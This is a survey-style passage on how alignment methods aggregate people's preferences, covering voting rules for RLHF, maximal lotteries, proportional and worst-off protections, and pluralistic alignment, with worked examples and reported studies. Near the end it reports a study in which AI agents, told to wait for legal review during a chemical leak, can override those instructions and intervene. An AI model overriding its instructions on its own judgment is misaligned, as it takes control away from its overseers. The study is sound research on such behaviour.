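Asking each person more questions helps only if the method takes into account which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their floor still applies to the Borda rule and to maximal lotteries, which ignore this information, even when each person makes several comparisons.

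Ge and colleagues use those links to infer how preferences vary across a population. They assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that people always pick the response they like better. Suppose annotators compare a blunt and a gentle answer to each of two questions, and both comparisons split 50:50. If nearly everyone who chose blunt the first time chose it again, the population contains two camps. If they split evenly the second time, it probably doesn't. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, over a wide enough variety of responses, are enough to recover the whole distribution of people's weights. A developer could then maximize total welfare, Nash welfare or anything else that depends on those weights.

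They also prove that a single comparison per person is enough to maximize total welfare. This is consistent with the example of the two towns because the proof assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. The model scales everyone's list of weights to the same length, so people differ only in what they care about. If one person cares ten times as much as another about everything, the method still counts them equally. The method also requires comparisons that cover every direction in the space of features, which the previous section showed are hard to get.

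Instead of making a second comparison, annotators can say whether they *strongly* prefer one response to the other. One such answer per person is enough to recover the whole distribution, for almost any threshold of "strongly". Ge and colleagues note that many datasets already record these answers. But the proof assumes that everybody uses the same threshold and that the developer can control how much the two responses differ.

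Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask people to pick the best of three responses. Suppose responses A, B and C are equally popular on average, so every pair splits 50:50. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each wins a third of the three-way choices. If A and B appeal to almost exactly the same people, C wins about half and the other two about a quarter each. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these two cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices reveal both the average utilities and how they vary together, up to a common scale and shift, if utilities are normally distributed across the population.

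Developers could also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary for one of them, and then chooses. The evidence drifts faster when the utility gap between the options is larger, so people with strong preferences tend to decide quickly. In the two towns, people with strong views would take on average about three-quarters as long as those with mild views. People would therefore choose the blunt answer faster than the gentle one in North, and more slowly in South.

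Echenique and colleagues turn this into a formula that weights each choice by its response time. With enough data, the weighted average equals the population's average utility gap, even if each person makes only one choice, and the distortion falls to 1. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They scored each method by how closely the direction of its estimate matched that of the average of the participants' individual estimates, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method reached about 0.998, while standard training levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

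The improvement is small, and choices about money and delay are much simpler than choices between two long answers to a moral question, where reading speed would affect response times. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning the amount of evidence they need before deciding. If some people are more cautious, their caution will look like indifference. None of these methods helps people who make no comparisons, whose case comes later.

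### Comparing strength between people

Each method needs an assumption that puts different people's utilities on one scale. Ge and colleagues assume everyone has the same overall strength of preference, while Echenique and colleagues assume everyone has the same boundary. Choices alone can't fully test these assumptions. If someone always picks their favourite, multiplying all their utilities by ten changes none of their picks.

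If Arrow was right that comparing strength of preference between people makes no sense, the two towns do not differ in total welfare, because there is no such quantity. Echenique and colleagues disagree. They cite the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who showed in 1977 that a utilitarian rule becomes possible once utilities are comparable to some degree, and they treat response time as a measure of strength of preference.

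People sometimes justify adding up utilities with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains, the theorem assumes that society's preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Society's preferences must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not supply the weights. Doubling one person's weight has the same effect as doubling their utilities, so choosing the weights again raises the question of how to compare different people's utilities.

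Another approach is to put everyone's preferences on a common scale as a rule of fairness, like one person, one vote. This doesn't require judging whose feelings are stronger, and nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly about everything. Its weakness is that some people have more at stake than others. A patient whose life depends on a decision would get the same total influence as a visitor who finds it mildly annoying.

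Nash welfare avoids part of the problem, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by ten and leaves the ranking the same. But the scores also depend on what counts as a utility of zero for each person, and someone has to decide that. Adding 10 to every utility in the earlier example changes the scores from 4 and 3 to 144 and 143, which makes the two responses almost equal.

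Amartya Sen proposed partial comparability, a middle position in which people can compare strengths of preference roughly, without an exact exchange rate. This seems the most useful approach for a developer. In North, the blunt answer has the higher total unless a unit of utility for the people with mild views is worth more than 1.35 units for those with strong views. That margin is too narrow for a cautious developer to rely on. When one group could lose their lives and another a few minutes, almost any plausible exchange rate gives the same answer.

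## Choosing an aggregation rule deliberately

A developer can replace the default Borda rule before training the reward model, between the reward model and the policy, or in the finished system each time it answers a prompt. Conitzer and colleagues sketch designs for all three. Other researchers have since worked out particular rules in detail, and some have tried them on data.

### Combining judgements during training

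In the jury design of Conitzer and colleagues, the designers must state a rule for merging the jurors' rankings before the reward model trains on them. Suppose the 23 voters are the jury and the rule is ranked pairs. The merged ranking is B, C, A, which gives three training pairs: B over C, C over A and B over A. These pairs don't contradict each other, so a reward model can fit all of them, whereas it could not fit all of the voters' own majorities. Under the Borda rule, the merged ranking would be C, B, A, and the trained model would favour C instead of B.

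Like majority labels, the merged ranking leaves out how close the contest was. Twelve of the 23 voters prefer A to B, but the reward model learns only "B over A". The design also requires 23 rankings from a jury of 23, where ordinary RLHF needs one. The reward model must also score responses that no jury has seen. A linear reward model can misrank responses even when it learns from a single consistent voter, so the trained model may lack properties that the voting rule has.

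In Conitzer and colleagues' other training design, the developer records features of each annotator and trains a model to predict how a person with given features would rate any response. The developer then draws a large sample of feature profiles that matches the population the system affects, predicts a rating for each profile, and combines the ratings into a reward using a stated formula, such as the average. Without the features, the method is the same as the ordinary pooled reward model.

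This design separates the people who give feedback from the people whose views count. Even if half the annotators come from two countries, the sample of profiles can still match the whole population. Annotators could also choose how to answer, such as with approvals, rough ratings ("between 7 and 9") or written comments, because another model would convert their answers into numbers.

The drawback is that most of the ballots are predictions. These predictions are largely guesswork for a group that supplied few annotators, and a person who disagrees with others of the same age, country and religion gets a ballot that reflects the group's average view. Averaging ratings also assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, which the previous section showed is hard to defend.

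### Voting each time the system answers

Conitzer and colleagues' most radical proposal replaces fine-tuning with a vote on each prompt. The system would generate many candidate responses, predict how a representative sample of people would rate each one, run a vote on those predictions, and return the winner. A developer could change the voting rule without retraining anything, but each answer would take as much computing as many ordinary ones, plus the vote.

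In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) built a small system that chooses responses by vote. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of a few shared functions, so people's models differ only in a handful of weights. A jury of these models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks one. When a society's values change, new participants answer a short set of questions and the developer fits only their weights, leaving the shared functions and the language model unchanged.

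The demonstration used simulated people. Freedman took six shared functions from a psychological questionnaire about morality: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She then set by hand how strongly people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries might weigh each one, with a mix of traditional and reforming views in every century. Each simulated person made 20 comparisons. Reward models fitted to those comparisons ranked pairs of new responses the same way as the person's true weights in 86 to 91 per cent of cases.

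Juries of 30 then voted on ten candidate answers to each of three questions. Freedman drew every type of jury 200 times and counted the ballots by four rules. For juries with ten members from each century, the most frequent winners were:

| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same legal and political rights as men? | No, because heaven set man over woman | Extend the vote to women in orderly steps, since their war work has earned it |
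| Should marriage be a lifelong union with the husband as head? | Yes, he governs the household as a king governs the realm | Yes, he has earned the final word, though he should listen |
| Should the state try and punish accused witches? | Yes | Yes |

The same jury refuses women equal rights or offers them the vote depending on how the system counts its ballots. This is probably because the traditional answer has the most first-place rankings. The compromise has fewer, so instant runoff tends to eliminate it early even though many jurors rank it second. Freedman prefers instant runoff because it is independent of clones, but under that rule the compromise on women's rights would have lost.

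The witchcraft result shows how little these juries resemble real ones. A jury drawn only from the simulated 20th century also votes to punish witches. Most actual voters of that century would have said that there are no witches to punish, but the simulated voters' six moral weights can't represent a belief about facts. Freedman acknowledges that the winners within a single century largely follow from the weights she chose, so the comparison between rules is more useful. All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases for single-century juries and in one of three for mixed juries. That fits the theory, since rules can only produce different winners when voters disagree, but three questions are too few to show how often the choice of rule matters.

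Freedman also asks how far a jury can lag behind the population. Suppose the developer recruits new jurors every round and keeps those from the last ω rounds, and suppose the population's values move by at most δ per round. Then

distance between jury and population ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The estimation error comes from fitting each juror's weights on a few comparisons, and the sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is the error from keeping jurors from earlier rounds, which is at most 2δ with five rounds. A longer window gives a larger jury with more outdated views, so the best length depends on how fast views change.

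The bound measures distance only in terms of the shared functions. If people come to care about something that none of these functions captures, refitting the weights will not account for it, and the bound will not show that it is missing. The jury can also choose only among the answers the language model has written. Freedman counts this as a safety advantage, because the model proposes answers but does not decide between them. It is also a limitation, because no aggregation rule can select an answer the model did not propose.

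### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any single winner loses to some other response. A maximal lottery instead assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other assignment beats it by majority margin on average.

For the 23 voters it takes a few lines to find. C beats A by 7 votes, B beats C by 3, and A beats B by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. The lottery's average margin is

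- against A: 7c − b
- against B: a − 3c
- against C: 3b − 7a

None of these margins can be negative, because an option would beat the lottery if its margin were. The three margins, multiplied by a, b and c respectively, add up to zero. In a cycle all three probabilities are positive, so each margin must be zero. That gives b = 7c and a = 3c. Since the probabilities add up to 1, c is 1/11. The lottery chooses A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent.

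Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B does well because its only defeat is by a single vote. C, which standard training would favour, gets the lowest probability.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the rule as failing monotonicity, the requirement that an option never lose probability because a voter moves it up. Suppose one of the four voters who rank A, C, B moves C to the top. C now beats A by 9 votes instead of 7, and the other margins stay the same. The probabilities of A, B and C become 3/13, 9/13 and 1/13, so C drops from 9.1 per cent to 7.7 per cent even though a voter ranked it higher. This happens because the change weakens A, the only option that beats B, and B gains probability from both A and C.

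Nobody can list every response a language model might write, so developers have to find the lottery indirectly. One method is Nash learning from human feedback, which is named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory and is unrelated to Nash welfare. The developer replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score each response. Two policies then play a game in which each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers its response. The developer trains the policy against versions of itself until no rival policy would win more than half the time.

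Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. It also achieves the best possible distortion for anonymous comparisons. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Even with this penalty, the guarantee holds relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the original, whereas standard RLHF has no such guarantee.

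A lottery spreads its probability only when majorities are cyclic or tied. If one response beats every other by 51 to 49, it gets all the probability, and the 49 per cent never see an answer they prefer. Exact copies of a response are harmless because they share the original's probability. But if 51 per cent of annotators slightly prefer a reworded version of the winning answer, that version gets all the probability, however small the difference.

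Randomness suits some uses better than others. It is easy to accept a chatbot that varies its answers to a disputed question over thousands of conversations, but a hospital would find it harder to explain to a family why it let a 64 per cent chance decide one patient's treatment.

### Giving each view its share

If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, a proportional rule would give the first answer 51 per cent of the time. The simplest such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows their first choice. The rule is milder than its name suggests, because nobody knows in advance who will be drawn. Among the 23 voters, A would win 35 per cent of the time, B 39 per cent and C 26 per cent.

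Pairwise comparisons don't reveal first choices, however. Two populations can produce identical win rates and have different favourites. Kim and colleagues get around this by working out the most supporters an option could have. Everyone whose first choice is A must prefer A to C, and only 8 of the 23 voters do, so at most 8 people can have A as their favourite. By the same reasoning, B has at most 11 supporters, the number who prefer it to A, and C has at most 10, the number who prefer it to B. The method gives each option a probability in proportion to its maximum:

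| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, pushed to its limit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Random dictatorship (exact first-choice shares) | 35% | 39% | 26% |

The maximums add up to 29, which is more than the 23 actual voters, so the method can give a group less than its share. Every group still gets at least 23/29 of its share, or 79 per cent, and A's supporters get exactly that minimum. The developer can compute this figure from the comparisons, and so judge how well the rule is working, without knowing who belongs to which group. When only two options have any first-choice supporters and everybody ranks the rest below them, each group gets exactly its share. With many options the guarantee may be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule using pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of each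 group's share for every population, where M is the number of options, so the limit for 20 options is a tenth.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule, which gives the 51 per cent everything. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that moves the rule from proportionality at β = 0 towards majority rule as β grows. Probability then concentrates on the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is B in the 23-voter example. If one option beats all the others by majority, that option wins.

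A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training and Nash learning each recommended films that people preferred to a random film 77 to 78 per cent of the time, but both gave the supporters of at least one film nothing. The proportional rule gave every group at least 49 per cent of its share, but its recommendations beat a random film only 60 per cent of the time. That is a large loss for a film recommender, since most people would rather have a good film than a representative one.

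The evidence from language models is less clear. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under the proportional rule and compared the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On artificial questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9 per cent of its share under the proportional rule and practically nothing under DPO. On ordinary instructions, the figures were 50 and 38 per cent when groups wanted different styles, and 14 and 13 per cent when they wanted different levels of expertise. The figures for ordinary instructions are rough, because another language model, GPT-4.1, both made the comparisons and judged which group each answer suited.

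Standard training sometimes leaves minorities with more influence than they had in the film example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyzes systems that choose between two options at a time, with exactly the probabilities predicted by a linear model fitted to the pooled comparisons. If such a system meets the same mix of choices as in training, its average effect on people's welfare is the same as picking a random annotator for each decision and following that person's choice. The minority loses its influence when further training pushes the policy towards the highest score. How hard a developer optimizes is therefore part of the voting rule, although most developers would call it an engineering setting.

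Proportional rules count first choices and ignore how much everyone else dislikes those choices. If 5 per cent of people want a model to insult a religious minority, the rule gives them up to 5 per cent of the answers. To prevent this, a developer would have to exclude such answers beforehand, and the rule provides no way to decide which ones.

### Protecting the people who do worst

A welfare-based rule can take account of how much people dislike an outcome. Suppose three board members of a food charity align a system that assigns donations. In half of its decisions it chooses between a large recipient and a remote one. Two members prefer the large recipient by 4 units of utility, and the third prefers the remote one by 2. In the other half it chooses between a poorer neighbourhood and a richer one, and all three prefer the poorer by 1 unit. Every sensible rule will send the second kind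 of donation to the poorer neighbourhood. The rules differ on the first kind. The table gives each member's welfare compared with a system that flips a coin every time:

| Rule | Chance of choosing the large recipient | First two members (each) | Third member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Highest average with nobody below zero | 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
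| Random dictatorship | 67% | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Highest welfare for the worst-off | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the rule in the last row to groups instead of board members. It optimizes the policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This is close to the guarantee for the worst off that Gabriel guesses people would want behind a veil of ignorance.

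The table also shows the usual objection. Compared with the policy that has the highest average, the first two members give up 1 unit each so that the third can gain half a unit. Ten thousand people in their position would have to make the same sacrifice, because the rule ignores how many people lose. Whoever draws up the list of groups also has great power. If a group that does badly under every policy is on the list, its utilities will determine the outcome, but its members get no special protection if the developer merges them into a larger group. Kim and colleagues point out that methods of this type generally assume the developer knows who belongs to which group, which is often untrue. These methods also need utilities that are comparable between groups, and more data than one comparison per person.

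*Algorithmic Impact* offers a milder form of protection, shown in the second row of the table. The developer maximizes average welfare but sets a floor below which no individual's welfare, or no group's average, may fall. As in the linear models of earlier sections, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a recipient's size, distance and poverty. The method summarizes all the system's choices in one list of numbers, which the paper calls the system's impact. The list has one number per feature, which measures how far the choices shift outcomes towards that feature, compared with coin flips. Multiplying each number by the person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's welfare.

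Both the average and every floor are then linear in the impact, so finding the best policy is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves exactly. A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the charity, the third member's weight rises from 1/3 to 4/3, four times that of each colleague. With these weights, the board's weighted total is the same for the large recipient and the remote one, so any mix of the two scores equally well.

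The floor need not be zero. A developer could let each person lose at most 5 per cent of the best they could have got, or raise a common floor as high as possible, which gives the rule for the worst-off again. In another version, people accept a loss if it brings enough benefit to everybody. The developer sets a level of "public spirit" between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people accept no loss at all. The third board member would have to accept the highest-average policy at any level from 0.25 up, since a personal loss of 0.25 brings an average gain of 0.75. The paper also describes the opposite limit, a cap on how much the others may lose to accommodate one person.

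The researchers applied the framework to real choices in four areas. People chose which of two patients should get a kidney, which organization should receive donated food, which of two language-model responses was better, and whom a vehicle should spare in a trolley problem, where somebody will die either way. The researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices. The table gives the share of a person's other choices that those weights predicted, and how much total welfare random dictatorship would lose compared with the best policy:

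| Area | Choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 41.8% |

In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly wants the opposite. None of the four datasets showed this pattern. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features count in an option's favour and differed over how much they count. In the trolley problems, people often also disagreed about whether a feature counts for or against an option.

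The harm floors were tested on language-model responses with 2,387 annotators from five countries. Under the highest-average policy, standard RLHF and random dictatorship, some annotators were worse off than if the system had picked responses by coin flip. The floors removed these losses, but higher floors lowered average welfare. A few annotators accounted for most of that drop. Without them, the policy could have moved back towards what everyone else wanted.

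It matters a good deal whether those few annotators really have unusual values or the method has misjudged them. The floor protects each person's estimated preferences, and for language-model responses the estimates mispredicted one choice in four. If a person's weights are badly off, the floor may leave others worse off to protect that person from something they would have liked. For trolley problems the estimates were barely better than guessing, so a floor would guarantee very little to anyone in particular. Kidney allocation is the most promising case. The simple weights predicted nearly 88 per cent of choices, and people contradicted themselves on about 7 per cent of repeated questions, so no method could have done much better. A floor also requires preferences to estimate, and a later section discusses limits on harm for parties who cannot report any.

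### What each rule protects and what it costs

| Rule | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Merged jury rankings | Whatever the stated voting rule protects, on the responses the jury saw | Many rankings per prompt; close votes look like unanimous ones |
| Predicted ratings from a representative sample | Groups with too few annotators | Relies on predictions and on a common scale for ratings |
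| Jury vote on each answer | The freedom to inspect and change the rule or the jury | More computing per answer; limited to the candidates on the slate |
| Maximal lottery, Nash learning | Majority preferences, with the best worst-case total welfare | A bare majority can take everything; extra support can hurt an option |
| Proportional rule | A share of influence for each first choice | Lower average satisfaction; also gives a share to abusive views |
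| MaxMin-RLHF | The worst-off group | Possibly large losses for everyone else; depends on who defines the groups |
| Harm floors | Every person or group, down to a set level | Some average welfare; needs good estimates of individual preferences |

A developer can combine several of these rules. A proportional rule makes sense for a chatbot that talks about politics, once other limits have removed abusive answers, because each view will be represented over many conversations. Kidney allocation calls for a floor because later decisions can't make up for a bad one. Nash learning is the natural replacement when a developer has only anonymous comparisons and wants one policy for everyone, as is now the case for most developers of language models.

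Each choice requires setting a number that no theorem determines: the height of the floor, the level of public spirit, the strength of β, or the length of the jury's window. *Algorithmic Impact* concedes that such settings concentrate power in whoever chooses them. Ordinary RLHF also concentrates power in whoever chooses the annotators, but it has no equivalent number that an outsider could ask a company to change.

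## Preserving disagreement instead of settling it

The rules in the previous section all produce one policy for everyone. Many questions people ask a chatbot don't require that. Two users who disagree about assisted dying can get different answers, or the same answer that sets out both views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to preserve disagreement, and much of the later research uses its terms.

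### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Suppose a user asks whether the law should let doctors help patients to die, and a survey of the user's country finds these views:

| View | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Allow it for terminally ill patients | 60% |
| Ban it | 25% |
| Allow it for anyone whose suffering is unbearable | 12% |
| Doctors should press severely disabled people to accept it | 3% |

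An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If the developer sets the threshold for agreement at 10 per cent, the model includes a view held by 12 per cent of people. At 15 per cent, it would omit that view. A plain list also gives that view as much room as one held by 60 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that the models of 2024 were poor at this.

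A steerable model answers from a perspective that somebody specifies. A hospital chaplain preparing a talk could ask for the Catholic position and get the case for a ban, argued from Catholic teaching. Somebody has to decide which perspectives are available, and the fourth view in the table probably shouldn't be one of them. Broad labels also encourage stereotypes, since plenty of Catholics disagree with their church about this. It is also hard to check whether a model has adopted a perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models steered towards the decision policies of particular organizations. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though the models differed greatly in how closely they followed an organization's way of deciding.

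A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. In 100 conversations, it would argue for the first view 60 times and recommend putting pressure on disabled people three times. Sorensen and colleagues suggest filtering out unreasonable answers first, which would leave the other three views with 62, 26 and 12 per cent. This approach is more useful for simulating a survey than for giving advice, because someone who wants advice gets one view at random and may not learn that there are others. The model also requires a target population, which is hard to choose for a chatbot with users all over the world.

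Standard training seems to affect the three forms of pluralism differently. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that it makes models less distributionally pluralistic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that this training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long answers usually include several perspectives.

### Reproducing a split with several reward models

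A single reward model can produce only one ranking. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a set of reward functions and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

Four reward functions are enough for the 23 voters of the earlier sections:

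| Ranking produced by the reward function | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2/23 |
| A, C, B | 6/23 |
| B, C, A | 11/23 |
| C, A, B | 4/23 |

The functions that put C above A have a total weight of 15/23, those that put B above C have 13/23, and those that put A above B have 12/23. These weights match the share of voters in each majority, so they preserve the cycle in the voters' preferences.

However, the four functions do not match the voters' own rankings. Only nine voters rank B, C, A, and two rank C, B, A, an order that none of the functions gives. If a developer used the set to weight each option by its share of first choices, C would get 17 per cent instead of its true 26 per cent. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise data, and removing it would require asking voters for more than pairwise comparisons.

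In practice a set only needs to be approximately calibrated. Halpern and colleagues measure its error by the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over pairs of responses. They prove that a small set can keep this error low, for the same reason that an opinion poll can use a small sample. If a developer could copy the reward functions of k annotators chosen at random, the expected squared gap would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, the typical gap would be at most 10 percentage points, regardless of the population's size.

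But developers can't observe anybody's full reward function, and finding a perfectly calibrated set from the shares alone is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. So Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the observed shares and each later one on the errors that remain, readjusting all the weights after each step. The method requires several annotators per comparison and a record of how they split, not just the majority label.

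They tested the method on four datasets, with sets of up to eight reward models built from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. On new prompts, two to four models together usually matched the annotators' splits better than any single function that picks a winner for each pair. The improvement levelled off at about six models. That comparison is easy to win, because when 63 per cent of annotators prefer a response, a function that only picks winners is off by 37 points. A single Bradley–Terry model could also predict 63 per cent, but it couldn't supply several policies that each answer from a consistent point of view. This seems to me the better reason for using a set.

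A developer who has one policy for each reward function can use these policies for any of the three forms of pluralism: show the user every policy's answer, choose the policy that fits the user, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

A set can match the population overall and still contain a function that favours responses nearly everyone would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove only a loose limit on this. Up to half the weight may still go to functions that disagree with people's judgements more than three times as often as the best possible function does (with some further allowance for calibration error). In their datasets, even the best function would disagree with at least 16 per cent of the judgements. A developer would still need to inspect each policy before releasing it.

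### Personal models, group models and taking turns

Personalisation is steering in which the system infers the perspective from the user's behaviour. With the four reward functions above, if a user picks A over B, the system can rule out the ranking B, C, A. The remaining reward functions have weights 2, 6 and 4, so A is this user's favourite with probability 8/12. If the user also picks A over C, A is certain to be the favourite, provided the user's views match one of the four. Other methods train a reward model for each person, or learn a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises someone's past choices. Most users give little feedback, so these methods rely on assumptions about how people's tastes vary.

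The main drawback is that people hear less from those who disagree with them. A user who once argued for a ban on assisted dying might get only arguments for a ban from then on. Halpern and colleagues cite this risk of echo chambers as a reason to keep the number of reward functions small. Users can then choose among a few broad outlooks, each of which must also suit many other people.

A developer can also build a model for each group. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, *Modular Pluralism*, which combines a general model with smaller models trained for particular communities and uses another model to merge their answers. The 2026 paper instead trains one small model to give several perspectives itself. A single model is simpler to run, but a community that controls its own model can correct it without negotiating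 with everyone else.

But someone has to draw the boundaries between groups, and a Catholic doctor might reasonably belong to two. Halpern and colleagues point out that demographic and political traits explain only part of people's disagreement, and that very small groups may not provide enough training data.

Stakeholders who must share a system can sometimes take turns. Suppose five patients share a hospital room, and three want the radio on while two want silence. If they vote every hour, the radio plays all day. If the system instead follows the preference of a randomly chosen patient each hour, the two who want silence get it 40 per cent of the time on average, but they have an 8 per cent chance of getting none in five hours. A rota removes the luck by serving, each hour, the group that is furthest behind its proportional share, counting the hour about to start. The order is then radio,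 silence, radio, silence, radio, which gives each group exactly its share.

The patients can do better still if they care about different hours, for example if the two mainly want to sleep after lunch and the three mainly want the evening news. But turns work only if the decision recurs, the stakes are similar each time and everyone stays long enough to get a turn. A single donated kidney can't be shared in turns, and a patient who goes home after the first hour gets nothing from the rota.

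### Whose ratings, and how developers combine them

Most systems still learn one policy from everyone's feedback. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied how that policy depends on who gives the feedback and how developers process it. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some objectionable answers.

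About three people on average rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not a difference in points on the scale, because the statistical model estimates odds. People within the same group also often disagreed. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, every group tested scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. Anyone training a model for "conservatives" or "women" would therefore still have to settle many disagreements.

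Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores matched human experts' in 85 per cent of cases. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 4.6 points.

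These results don't show that some groups give better feedback. Black participants and conservatives had rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini then scored every model by the same standard. Black participants might have ranked the models differently.

The technical choices often mattered more than whose ratings the researchers used. The next table shows how far toxicity fell under five ways of handling disagreement:

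| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each response | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should preserve it, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. Averaging erases the record of who disagreed as completely as a majority vote does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, and the difference was not statistically clear. The average does keep some information about how strongly people felt. The last row is weak evidence because raters fully agreed on only about 15 per cent of the responses, which left that model with far less data.

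Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. It fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. In models trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimization, which scores several sampled answers and reinforces the better ones. Direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.243 when it trained on toxicity alone, so adding the second value made the reduction smaller.

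All these experiments produced single policies and mainly measured how toxic the answers were. They are good evidence that routine choices about data affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show whether the raters would feel better represented by any of the models.

### When everyone gets the same outcome

An outcome is divisible if different stakeholders can get different results, and shared if they all get the same one. A chatbot's answers about assisted dying are mostly divisible. The treatment of one unconscious patient is shared, so letting the relatives and the doctors each steer the system toward their own perspective would only produce conflicting recommendations.

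*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes what happens when a system that tracks several values has to act. It can weigh the values against each other, break the tie arbitrarily or hand the decision to a person. Weighing the values brings back the aggregation that pluralism was supposed to avoid. Handing the decision to a person is often sensible, but that person then faces the same conflict, and nobody can review every decision of a system that makes thousands a day.

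The system also cannot always avoid the choice by giving a balanced answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of monitoring an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. Their instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemical escape. Each agent can either enter a code to intervene or wait while the leak gets worse.

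They tested nine models on this scenario and two others, each with five wordings and five levels of seriousness. In the most extreme case, rewording a scenario without changing anything morally relevant shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. This is a problem for distributional pluralism because a model that intervenes in half of its runs could seem to represent a divided public when it is only reacting to phrasing.

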